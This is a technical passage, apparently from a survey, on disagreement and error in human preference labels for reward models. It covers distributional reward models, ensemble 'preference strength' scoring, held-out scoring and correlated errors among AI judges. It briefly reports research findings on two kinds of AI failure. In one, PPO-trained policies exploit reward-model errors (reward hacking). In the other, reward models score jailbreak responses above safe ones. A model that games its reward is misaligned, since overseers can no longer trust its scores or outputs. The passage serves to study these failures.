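| Divided | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Divided, significant preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

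The models were about as confident on divided pairs as on agreed ones, and on MultiPref they were most confident where annotators disagreed most strongly. Training on all labels lowered confidence everywhere but did not make the models less confident on divided pairs than on agreed ones. In principle it could have, since the Bradley–Terry loss favours a probability near 0.5 wherever labels split evenly. The models did become less confident on ties, so they could evidently detect when two responses were similar. They probably treat divided pairs differently because the responses often differ a lot, for example in length, and a model that gives each response a single score can produce a small gap only by rating both about equally good.

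AI judges are no better at detecting disagreement among annotators. A judge using the prompt from the Arena-Hard benchmark named a winner on 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs where annotators disagreed and 73.1% of those where they agreed. When annotators were split over whether the model should comply or refuse, the judge chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Labels from such a judge would make a disagreement over policy look like a settled preference for compliance.

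### What one score learns from pooled labels

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) explains what happens when people with different aims label data for one reward model. *Hidden context* is the paper's term for anything that affects a label but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity, instructions or purpose. If u(a, z) is the value of response a in context z, the reward model has to combine these values across all contexts into a single score for a.

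With unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, Bradley–Terry training provably ranks responses by their Borda count, a well-known voting rule that here scores each response by its average probability of beating the alternatives. This ranking can contradict the majority on a particular pair. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, for an average of 0.6. B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, for an average of 0.7. The fitted scores put B first and give it a 58% chance of beating A, even though 60% of annotators prefer A.

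Pooled comparisons also lose the strength of each person's preference. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly high-income students, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 20% of users gain 10 units from the information and 80% lose 1, mentioning it yields an average gain of 1.2, but 80% of the labels favour the response that leaves it out. They also prove that no algorithm can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. The ranking learned from pooled comparisons matches the average if people's opinions vary in the same way around every response, but that condition fails when some responses are more divisive than others.

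One experiment used Anthropic's preference data, in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. It tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of the jailbreaks. Training only on the harmlessness labels cut this to 3.7%, but accuracy on helpfulness was 49.5%, about the same as chance. Training on both sets of labels gave 25.1% on jailbreaks and 68.2% accuracy on helpfulness. The combined model could prefer harmful answers this often even if every label was correct, because the annotators were judging by different criteria.

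### Giving each response a spread of scores

A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each response, so that it can represent a response that some people love and others dislike. Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced a version that outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on the full set of annotators' labels, including ties and the strength of each preference. It works as follows:

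1. The model predicts μ and σ for each response.
2. The difference between the scores of A and B then follows a normal distribution with mean μ(A) − μ(B) and variance σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2ρσ(A)σ(B). The correlation ρ allows for people judging similar responses similarly. During training it equals the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a tuned constant between 0 and 1.
3. Fixed cut-offs convert this difference into labels. Between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference for A, and above 1.5 is a significant one. The same cut-offs apply to B on the negative side.
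4. Training minimises the KL divergence between the predicted probabilities of the five labels and the shares that annotators gave.
5. At test time, the response with the higher mean is the preferred one. The pair counts as more likely to be divided the lower the value of |μ(A) − μ(B)| − λ(σ(A) + σ(B)), with λ tuned on 500 other pairs.

Suppose the difference has a mean of 1. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that 84% of annotators prefer A, 16% call a tie and almost nobody prefers B. With a standard deviation of 2, it predicts 60% for A, 17% for a tie and 23% for B. An ordinary reward model estimates only the mean difference, so it cannot distinguish these pairs.

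Zhang and colleagues measured detection by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more divided than a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. For ordinary reward models, they treated a small score gap as a sign of division. With majority labels, this method scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2, slightly worse than guessing. The distributional model scored 0.615 and 0.582. A variant that predicts how many annotators will give each score from 1 to 5, and flags responses likely to get both 1s and 5s, scored 0.648 on HelpSteer2. The best result on each dataset is about 0.16 higher than the ordinary reward model's.

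The mean-and-variance model also predicted which response annotators preferred as accurately as the ordinary model (66.4% against 66.3% on MultiPref), so detecting disagreement did not reduce accuracy there. But with an AUROC of 0.648, it ranks a divided pair below an agreed one more than a third of the time. That is good enough to choose pairs for a person to inspect, though deleting every flagged pair would also remove many sound ones.

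Siththaranjan and colleagues instead used the spread to penalise responses that do badly on any of the pooled objectives, by scoring each response at a low quantile of its distribution. For a model that predicts probabilities over a fixed set of scores, this reduced the share of jailbreaks where it preferred the harmful answer from 32.1% to 13.4%, while helpfulness accuracy stayed at 66.2%.

The spread σ is hard to estimate from plain A-or-B labels. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that multiplying every μ and every σ by the same number leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. Zhang and colleagues' fixed cut-offs determine the scale, because rescaling would change the predicted share of ties. Fang and colleagues add labels recording whether each response passes a low and a high quality threshold. For a 3-billion-parameter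 model trained on MultiPref, this raised accuracy on RewardBench from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1%. Strong outside models supplied the extra labels, so part of the gain may be knowledge copied from them.

A normal distribution may also be the wrong shape for annotators' ratings. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that ratings in HelpSteer2 and MultiPref often form clusters or opposing camps. If half the annotators rate a response 1 and half rate it 5, a normal distribution fitted to their ratings peaks at 3, a score that nobody gave.

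### One divided pair under four treatments

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A and 40% prefer response B. A majority label records A as chosen, just as it would if everyone agreed, so widening the gap between their scores always lowers the loss.

With a soft label of 0.6 for A over B, the loss is −0.6 log σ(g) − 0.4 log σ(−g), where g is the reward gap between the two responses. The loss is lowest when g is log 1.5, or about 0.41, which is the gap that fits any 60–40 split. In both DPO and the reward-model route, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of A against B by e^(g/β). With β = 0.1, that factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If the reference policy was equally likely to write either response, the trained policy therefore picks A over B 98% of the time, rather than 60%. It would keep the 60–40 split only with β = 1, a much stronger penalty than developers normally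 use.

Flipping changes recorded labels one at a time, and here 40% of them favour B. A method that predicts the majority's opinion will probably treat these as mistakes and change them to A, which makes the data look unanimous. If it changes an A label to B instead, the model learns the minority's choice with the same false certainty.

Removing a disputed pair avoids directly teaching the model to prefer either response, but the model will still score both using what it has learned from other pairs. If those pairs mostly favour longer answers, it will prefer the longer answer here too. If developers remove every disputed pair of one kind, such as those about refusals, they also stop using the data to decide how the policy should behave in those cases.

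Fang and colleagues compared reward models trained on majority labels and soft labels from MultiPref. Majority labels gave higher accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark (75.9% against 71.7%) but lower accuracy on PPE-P (57.1% against 59.3%). The difference mattered more in PPO training. The policy trained with the majority-label reward model soon began to exploit that model's errors, and its quality fell, as measured by a separate 13-billion-parameter reward model. The policy trained with the soft-label model avoided this quick decline. Smaller gaps between reward scores may have helped by giving the policy less to gain from any single error.

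None of these treatments supplies the missing context. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models trained on a mix of opposite preferences tended to learn superficial cues such as text format. Writing down the preference behind each pair beforehand improved the AI labels and let conflicting pairs be kept apart. A 60–40 pair could then become two consistent pairs, with B chosen for a user who wants a short answer and A for one who wants detail.

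### How much of the disagreement is carelessness

Much of this disagreement may still be ordinary error. Zhang and colleagues found that false or broken output played a part in 24% of the divided HelpSteer2 pairs they classified. An annotator who misses a false statement has made a mistake, whatever style of answer they prefer. In the test sets, only 74 of the 178 divided MultiPref pairs and 69 of the 147 from HelpSteer2 had significant preferences on both sides. In the others, at least one side had only a slight preference, which could easily be an arbitrary choice.

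Treating disagreement as unreliability can also improve results. *RE-PO* (2025) gives each of MultiPref's 227 training annotators a reliability score and alternates between estimating which labels are right and how reliable each person is. DPO policies trained this way did better than ordinary DPO policies on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares responses, and the gains held with a different judge. This supports the view that some annotators are careless. However, someone who consistently prefers short answers in a group that likes long ones would also get a low reliability score, and an AI judge that also favors long answers would rate the resulting policy as better.

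The most direct check is to ask the same person again after a delay, because a settled preference should last, while a mistake or random choice often won't be repeated. In the three-day retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who had first called a response "much better" chose it again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%), so even strong preferences are less stable than a hard label implies.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some labels express no preference at all. One annotator in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which an annotator's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 57% to the absence of any real preference and 32% to opinions formed on the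 spot. Because these cases were selected for inconsistency, the percentages do not show how common either problem is in the whole dataset.

Ghafouri and colleagues also compared ratings of harmful requests that differed only in wording, and 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. The less consistent annotators gave harm ratings that were 13 points lower on average, and excluding them reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Inattention could explain much of this, although Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks and varied with the wording and content of the prompt. They acknowledge that repeat labels can miss differences in how annotators interpret a question. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean informative and one who always takes it to mean supportive will both look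 perfectly consistent.

Expert relabelling can catch factual errors that ordinary annotators repeat. MultiPref can be used to test this because two crowd workers and two screened experts labelled each pair. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) looked at the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too. The two groups named opposite winners on 9.2% of them. Chance could produce this rate without any real difference between experts and crowd workers. If ties are ignored and every annotator independently errs on about 18% of pairs, the groups would disagree just as often on such pairs. The experts also disagreed with each other on 50.1% of all pairs, so a single expert's label cannot settle a dispute about taste.

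Jha found one sign that near-ties are not the main cause of the disagreement. The two groups' majority labels differed on 48% of pairs when the models that wrote the responses were close in quality, and on 51% when they were far apart. If near-ties caused most of the disagreement, it should have fallen as the quality gap grew. The comparison is rough, since a much better model can still write a response that is only slightly better.

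An annotator's recorded reasons can show what they were judging, which a label alone cannot. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each label. In a second round they judged the explanations, including their own. A label counted as an error only if no one who had given it still accepted their own explanation, so two conflicting labels could both be valid. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) is stricter with preference data. It drops logically inconsistent labels as errors and accepts disagreement about how good each response is only if the order of the two stays the same. Under that rule, annotators who prefer the shorter answer and those who prefer the longer one could not both be right.

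A one-sentence explanation from the annotator would often show whether a label reflects a preference or a factual claim. "B is shorter" can be a valid reason even if most people want more detail, while "A gets the date wrong" can be checked. An annotator may stand by a false claim in the second round as firmly as in the first, so factual claims still need to be checked by an expert or against a reliable source.

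## Scoring each pair with several copies of a reward model

Most public preference datasets have one label per pair, and developers who use them cannot ask the annotators for a second label or a reason. A reward model trained on the whole dataset can serve as a second opinion. It learns the general pattern in the labels, so a pair where it scores the rejected response higher is an exception to that pattern, and some exceptions are labeling mistakes. One model's score also depends on random details of training, such as the order of the pairs, and averaging the scores of several separately trained copies removes much of that variation.

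Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) call this average score gap the pair's preference strength. Their paper, *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, is a revised version of *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. Most of their experiments use HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of about 170,000 comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Ten training runs, one number per pair

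The procedure has five steps:

1. Hold out 10% of the pairs for validation, which leaves about 153,000 for training.
2. Start from a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters.
3. Train ten reward models on the same pairs with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, each in a different random order.
4. For every pair i, compute the score gap dᵢₘ under each model m.
5. Record the mean and the standard deviation of the ten gaps:

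μᵢ = (1/10) Σₘ dᵢₘ  and  sᵢ = √[(1/10) Σₘ (dᵢₘ − μᵢ)²]

The mean μᵢ is the preference strength, which Wang and colleagues later use to set soft labels and margins. They call this voting, but it averages the gaps rather than counting how many models prefer each response, so one model with a very large gap can outweigh several with small gaps in the opposite direction.

Using the gap between a pair's two scores also removes any constant that one copy adds to all its scores for a prompt. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't determine this constant, so *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) had to add a penalty to the loss before combining raw scores from several reward models.

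### Preference strengths on HH-RLHF

About 25% of the HH-RLHF training pairs had a negative mean, so the ten models on average gave a higher score to the response labelled as rejected, even though all ten had been trained on that label. In OpenAI's Reddit summarisation data, about 15% of pairs had a negative mean. Many other pairs had means close to zero. Wang and colleagues print three examples, two of which appeared earlier as a probable mistake and an ambiguous pair. The last column gives the probability that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to the recorded label, calculated from the mean.

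| Chosen response | Rejected response | Mean | Standard deviation | Probability of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to give a singer's home address | Gives an address, with a warning that it may be out of date | 9.16 | 0.99 | 99.99% |
| Asks what kind of running the user likes | Asks what kind of program the user wants | 0.0027 | 0.22 | 50.1% |
| "That's a tough one" | A paragraph of study advice | −5.86 | 0.75 | 0.3% |

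The standard deviation was small for most pairs but had a long tail. When Wang and colleagues sorted the training pairs by mean and divided them into 20 groups, the standard deviation was lowest in the middle groups and rose towards both ends. They suggest that the copies disagree more on serious errors, at the negative end, because they are not fully confident in the wrong labels. They think the copies also disagree more on strong preferences, at the positive end, because those pairs may contain simple patterns that each copy learns differently.

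Much of the U-shape may arise because some copies spread their scores more widely than others. The copies would then disagree about the size of the gap but agree on its direction. If their scales differed by 10%, the standard deviation would be at least 0.59 for a mean of −5.86 and 0.92 for a mean of 9.16, compared with the reported values of 0.75 and 0.99. In the study example, the mean is nearly eight standard deviations below zero. A high standard deviation alone is therefore a poor reason to distrust a pair, and comparing it with the mean is a better way to tell whether the copies agree on the order.

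### Checking the scores against GPT-4

When the mean is negative, the models on average disagree with the annotator, and either could be wrong. To find out which, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel the validation pairs, which none of the ten models had trained on. They sorted these pairs by preference strength, split them into groups of 500 and counted how often GPT-4 picked the same response as the original annotator. GPT-4 agreed with the annotator on 95.6% of pairs in the group with the highest strength, 54.4% in the group nearest zero and 16.4% in the group with the lowest strength.

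This is the best evidence that preference strength tracks label quality, but it covers small slices of the data. The roughly 17,000 validation pairs make 34 groups, so the 16.4% describes only the lowest 3% of pairs. In the survey by Gao, Alon and Metzler, AI judges disagreed with 28–30% of the labels in Anthropic's data. If GPT-4 did the same here, it disagreed with about 5,000 validation labels, and the 418 in the lowest group are only 8 or 9% of them. Most of the labels that GPT-4 would change would then be outside that group, where preference strength is much less decisive.

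The sign of the gap is less reliable than these extreme groups suggest. In Wang and colleagues' training curves, single reward models agreed with roughly 66–71% of the original validation labels and 66–70% of GPT-4's. Because these rates are nearly equal, the models must have matched GPT-4 on about half of the pairs where it disagreed with the annotator, which is close to chance.

The same curves give a rough estimate of how many rejected labels are correct. Where GPT-4 agreed with the annotator, the models ordered about 80% of pairs the same way. If GPT-4 and the annotator agreed on 70% of all pairs, the models rejected labels that GPT-4 accepted on about 14% of all pairs. The models rejected about 31% of all labels, so nearly half of the rejected labels were correct by GPT-4's standard. Flipping every label with a negative gap would therefore spoil almost as many labels as it corrected,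 while flipping only the few per cent with the lowest gaps would mostly correct wrong labels.

GPT-4 is an imperfect standard. Wang and colleagues report that it agreed with human annotators 91% of the time and that the annotators agreed with each other 93%. Those rates are far above the 63–77% that Anthropic and OpenAI found among their own annotators, which suggests that the comparisons were easier than typical preference pairs.

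### Training on one tenth of the data at a time

Wang and colleagues next tested how preference strength affects training. They sorted the HH-RLHF training pairs by preference strength, split them into ten equal groups of about 15,000 and trained a reward model from scratch on each group. Models trained on either of the two weakest groups had validation accuracy below 50%, which is worse than guessing. Models trained on the next two groups scored about 50%, and those trained on the other six did better than guessing.

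Training on the group of pairs with the strongest preferences did not produce the best model. Training loss fell faster than for any other group, but validation loss rose, which is a sign of overfitting. Wang and colleagues think that the model learned little from these easy pairs beyond surface patterns.

When they flipped the labels in the two lowest groups and trained again, accuracy rose to about the level reached with ordinary data. They also started with the weakest pairs and gradually added stronger ones, and it took a large amount of good data to offset the harm the weak pairs did. When they started with the strongest pairs instead, validation accuracy did not decline with longer training as long as they left the weak pairs out. They concluded that the lowest 20% of the pairs are mostly incorrect, the next 20% ambiguous and the remaining 60% correct.

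The experiment does not fully support the conclusion about the lowest 20%, because sorting by the models' own scores makes the result likely even when no label is wrong. Suppose, for example, that 70% of a dataset's labels come from people who prefer the more detailed of two answers and 30% from people who prefer the shorter one. All ten models learn to favour detail, so every pair labelled in favour of the shorter answer gets a negative strength. A new model trained only on those pairs learns to favour brevity and matches 30% of the validation labels. If those pairs' labels are flipped before training, the model learns to favour detail and matches 70%. The lowest group therefore produces a model that does worse than chance, and flipping its labels fixes this, even though every annotator reported a real preference.

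HH-RLHF contains a division of this sort, between its helpfulness labels and its harmlessness labels. A helpfulness annotator who preferred a full answer to a risky question followed instructions, but the label conflicts with the harmlessness half of the data and may get a low score. GPT-4 would not necessarily confirm the label either, because Wang and colleagues asked it to choose the response that was both more helpful and more harmless. It therefore applied one combined standard to labels that people had given under two separate ones.

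### Errors that all ten copies share

Averaging ten scores reduces only the errors that differ between copies. If each copy's gap varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.75, the average of ten has a standard deviation of 0.75/√10, or about 0.24. An error that all ten make does not shrink, and it does not show up in the standard deviation. Wang and colleagues' copies have the same starting model, architecture and training pairs, so they probably share many errors.

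Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much it matters whether reward models share a pretrained model. They pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On data similar to their training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The largest ones averaged 69.2% on Anthropic's helpfulness data, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The models differed more on responses that one of them had scored highest among several samples. Reward models built on the same pretrained model as that one gave these responses clearly higher scores than the others did. Ten copies trained from one Llama 2 model will therefore tend to share the same mistakes.

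Using reward models with different pretraining helped but did not remove the errors they shared. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy against the average of five reward models with different pretraining seeds. On the helpfulness task, about half of the policy's answers became lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the data. On the summarisation task, the summaries doubled in length. These habits emerged because the policy was optimised for high scores, so the same biases probably do less damage when reward models only score existing pairs. Still, all the reward models were trained on the same preferences and the same kind of text, which is a reason to include less similar models in the vote.

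If the reward models share a bias toward longer answers, pairs in which the annotator rightly chose the shorter answer would get a negative strength. GPT-4 may have the same bias, even though Wang and colleagues' prompt tells it to ignore length, and its agreement with the ten models would then partly reflect that bias. The study example can't settle this, because its better answer is also much longer. The address example is more reassuring, since the models scored a seven-word refusal well above a longer reply. A developer can check a whole dataset by comparing how often the chosen response is the shorter one in pairs with negative strength and in the remaining pairs.

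### Scoring pairs with models that have not seen them

Another weakness of the HH-RLHF strengths is that every model was trained on the labels it scored. Training widens each pair's gap in the direction of its label, so this hides label errors and does not make correct labels look wrong. The effect seems modest after one pass through the data, since the ten models gave a negative mean gap to 25% of their training pairs, while single models ranked about 30% of validation pairs against their labels.

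The effect grows with further training. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy on the training pairs kept rising after the first pass, while validation accuracy stopped improving and sometimes fell. *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model for businesses, describes reward models that memorised so heavily that their performance collapsed on a second pass over the same data. The language model's developers trained for a single pass on about 4 million lower-quality pairs, after relabelling them with an ensemble of reward models. A reward model that has memorised every label gives every pair a positive gap, so the gap can no longer be used to flag doubtful labels.

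Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* by scoring each pair only with models that did not train on it. They split the dataset randomly into halves, train one model on each half and use it to score the other half. They do this three times with new splits, which produces six models in total and three scores for each pair. The models are DPO policies, and a pair's final score is the average of its three DPO losses. The loss is high when the gap is negative.

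These held-out scores are stable. Gao, Li and colleagues recorded the training step from which a model consistently ranked each of 300 test pairs correctly. Models learned the pairs in a similar order across 40 runs, which covered four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters and ten random subsets of the data for each. A pair's average held-out loss also correlated at 0.92 to 0.93 with the average step at which each model learned it. Models therefore usually learn a pair with a bad score late or never, whatever the random seed.

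A model may learn a pair late in training for reasons other than a wrong label. Gao, Li and colleagues ranked pairs from a small, carefully filtered dataset by difficulty, using scores from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. In one pair about 60% of the way from the easiest to the hardest, the task is to add 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012. The label is clearly correct, because the chosen response gives the right sum and the rejected one is wrong by a factor of about ten, but a model that cannot do the addition cannot work that out. Another pair at that level involves translating from Japanese into Filipino.

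The hardest pairs look more like labelling errors. In one, the user asks for punctuation in a short phrase about a ferry trip. The rejected response adds it, while the chosen one describes the scenery of the Pacific coast at length. Gao, Li and colleagues judged some of these pairs to be mislabelled and others to involve complex ideas or an unusual style.

They also flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in the same dataset, but this did not prevent the drop in quality that these pairs caused. The result seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who flipped only the lowest 20% of a noisier dataset, where the next 20% carried almost no signal in either direction. But flipping 40% of a cleaner dataset must reverse many correct labels, including those for sums like the one above, and this could easily cancel the benefit of correcting the few real errors at the very end of the ranking.

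Model size also affects which pairs are useful. Gao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models on growing shares of the data, adding the easiest pairs first, and fitted a curve to find the share that gave the best policy. It was 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion one and 81% for the 14-billion one. So about 17% of the pairs were too hard for the smallest model but useful to the largest, even though their labels were the same. The exact percentages depend on the fitted curve, but a score that changes with model size cannot measure label error alone.

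Scores from a separate model can help distinguish hard pairs from mislabeled ones. Gao, Li and colleagues compared their held-out losses with gaps from GPT-4 and from ArmoRM, a separate reward model. Hard pairs tended to have more negative gaps, but the distributions for easy, medium and hard pairs overlapped heavily. Many pairs that a model fails to learn therefore have labels that look normal when scored by a stronger model.

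Scoring pairs with a model that wasn't trained on them is also possible on a much larger scale. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, developers trained a "gold" reward model only on pairs that people had verified, then used it to filter tens of millions of public pairs from a separate pool. They kept an unverified pair if its label agreed with the gold model and also with either AI judges or their best current reward model. Downloading a ready-made reward model is easier, but it may already have been trained on the pairs it will score. The scorer in *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), an audit of public preference datasets, had been trained on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, so it would not be an independent judge of pairs from either.

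Held-out scoring prevents a reward model from scoring labels it has memorized. It doesn't correct for majority tastes, because a model trained on the other half of the data learns the same preference for detail or lists. Labels from annotators with minority views still get low scores, and so do labels on hard questions.

### The cost of ten runs

Wang and colleagues name the extra computation as a limitation of their method. They trained on a machine with eight A100 GPUs but do not give the total time, so the figures here are a rough estimate. If a response and its prompt average 300 tokens, one pass over the training pairs covers about 92 million tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model then needs around 9 hours on one A100 at 40% of its peak speed, so ten models need about 90 GPU-hours, or 11 hours on the whole machine. Scoring the pairs adds about a third to that. This computation is needed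 only once, since the strengths can be stored with the dataset and reused in later runs.

Held-out scoring takes about 30% as much compute as the method of Wang and colleagues. Training six models on half the data each amounts to three full passes, compared with their ten, and the scoring shrinks in the same proportion. Gao, Li and colleagues say reproducing their method on a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 8 GPU-hours on the newer H100. However, each scorer learns from only half of the labels. Splitting the data into ten parts instead of two would let each scorer learn from 90% of them, but it would then take nine full passes of training to get just one score per pair.

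Most uses probably need fewer than ten copies. Any single copy would almost certainly have flagged the study example, and extra copies matter mainly for pairs whose score difference is near zero, which are ambiguous no matter how precisely they are measured. Gao, Li and colleagues found that results improved with more scoring models, but settled on six as a compromise. They also found that scoring with a 3-billion-parameter model to choose data for a 7-billion-parameter model worked slightly less well than using models of the same size.

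Wang and colleagues suggest low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model fixed. Each copy then takes less computing to train, but copies that share almost all of their weights may also share more of their errors. For HH-RLHF, developers can skip the training because Wang and colleagues released the dataset with its preference strengths. Those strengths come from copies of Llama 2, however, and fewer of the same pairs would probably be difficult for a more capable model.

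## Voting across different models and AI judges

Ten copies of one reward model share a starting model and training data, so they make many of the same mistakes. Developers therefore also combine models with less in common, such as reward models built on different base models, or a panel of language models from different companies that each pick the better response. How much voting improves a label depends mostly on how often the models are wrong about the same pairs.

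### Rules for combining verdicts

Suppose three reward models score responses A and B. Two of them put A ahead, by 0.2 and 0.3, and the third puts B ahead by 3.0. Suppose also that the first two order 60% of pairs correctly and the third orders 90% correctly. The common rules then disagree about the label:

| Rule | Calculation | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Two of three favour A | A |
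| Average score gap | (0.2 + 0.3 − 3.0)/3 = −0.83 for A | B |
| Worst-case score gap | Lowest gap is −3.0 for A and −0.3 for B | None |
| Votes weighted by reliability | 80% chance that B is better | B |
| Abstention unless unanimous | The models disagree | None |

A developer can divide each model's score gaps by their typical size before averaging them, so that the model with the widest spread of scores doesn't dominate. Many AI judges only name a winner, so only their votes can be averaged, but the share of votes can serve as a soft label. The worst-case gap is positive only if every model prefers the same response, so using it to label pairs means requiring unanimity.

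### What a vote adds

If three judges are each right with probability p and err independently, their majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). For p = 0.75, this is 84.4%. With five such judges the majority is right 89.6% of the time, and with nine, 95.1%.

Agreement among the judges also indicates how reliable a label is. Three independent judges that are each right 75% of the time are unanimous on 44% of pairs, and they are right on 96% of those. When they split two to one, the majority is right only 75% of the time, the same as a single judge, because two opposing votes cancel out.

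Correlated errors reduce these gains. If the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, the average of n votes varies as much as the average of

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Five judges at ρ = 0.5 are therefore worth 1.7 votes, and no number of judges at that correlation is worth more than 1/ρ = 2.

This effective number of votes does not determine the majority's accuracy, because judges can share errors in different ways. For example, if five judges are each right 75% of the time and ρ = 0.5, the majority is right 82% of the time when the judges give one common verdict on half the pairs and independent verdicts on the rest. If the correlation arises because some pairs are harder for every judge, the majority can be right about 77% of the time, hardly better than one judge.

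### How often language models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. When both were wrong, models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company.

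Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, comparing each one only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Accurate models agree often even if their errors are unrelated. Two independent models that are right 90% of the time are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. Goel and colleagues therefore measured agreement beyond this expected level:

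similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement here uses the probabilities each model gives to the possible answers, so two nearly undecided models do not count as opposites.

A preference pair has only two possible labels, so two judges that are both wrong always give the same label. Adding judges therefore helps less when they are wrong on the same pairs. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.44, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 1.99 independent votes. Kohli also tested the judges on three sets of language-inference questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 human labels per question.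 On these, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes.

Hard questions explain only a little of this overlap in the judges' errors. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among questions that divided people to a similar degree, the average correlation on one set fell from 0.39 to 0.06. Wrong reference labels could explain some of the rest, since they cause every judge that answers correctly to be counted as wrong. But on the 179 questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent votes.

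Choosing judges from different companies only slightly reduced the correlation between their errors, which was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and decision models.

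Larger panels do not solve the problem either. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models were worth 2.0 to 2.2 votes on the same kinds of inference question and 1.7 on judging whether comments were toxic. They also measured how closely the models' vote shares matched the spread of human labels, which matters if the shares are used as soft labels. On the inference questions, the 32 models matched it about as closely as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would. They project that doubling the panel to 64 would add at most about 0.1 person.

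### Weighting votes by reliability

When judges differ in quality, a developer would like to give the better ones more weight without first checking their verdicts by hand. The Dawid–Skene method, which Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, estimates reliability from the votes alone. For preference pairs, each judge j has two unknown rates: aⱼ, the chance of voting A when A is better, and bⱼ, the chance of voting B when B is better. The method works as follows:

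1. For each pair i, set qᵢ, the probability that A is better, to the share of judges who voted A.
2. Estimate the judges' rates as if these probabilities were correct. The rate aⱼ is the sum of qᵢ over the pairs where judge j voted A, divided by the sum of qᵢ over all pairs. The rate bⱼ is the same calculation with 1 − qᵢ and votes for B. Let π be the average of all the qᵢ.
3. Recompute each qᵢ with Bayes' rule. Start with the odds π/(1 − π), multiply by aⱼ/(1 − bⱼ) for every judge who voted A and by (1 − aⱼ)/bⱼ for every judge who voted B, then convert the result back to a probability.
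4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The final qᵢ can serve as a soft label. If the order of the responses is random and a judge is equally accurate whether A or B is better, each vote multiplies the odds of the chosen response by p/(1 − p), where p is the judge's accuracy. A vote from a judge with 90% accuracy multiplies the odds by 9, and a vote from a judge with 60% accuracy multiplies them by 1.5. In the example above, the 90% judge chose B and the two 60% judges chose A, so the odds for B are 9/(1.5 × 1.5) = 4, or a probability of 80%.

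The method can find these reliabilities because more accurate judges agree with the others more often. Suppose three judges are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The best judge then agrees with each of the others on 58% of pairs, while the other two agree with each other on 52%. If every judge is better than chance, no other set of accuracies produces those rates.

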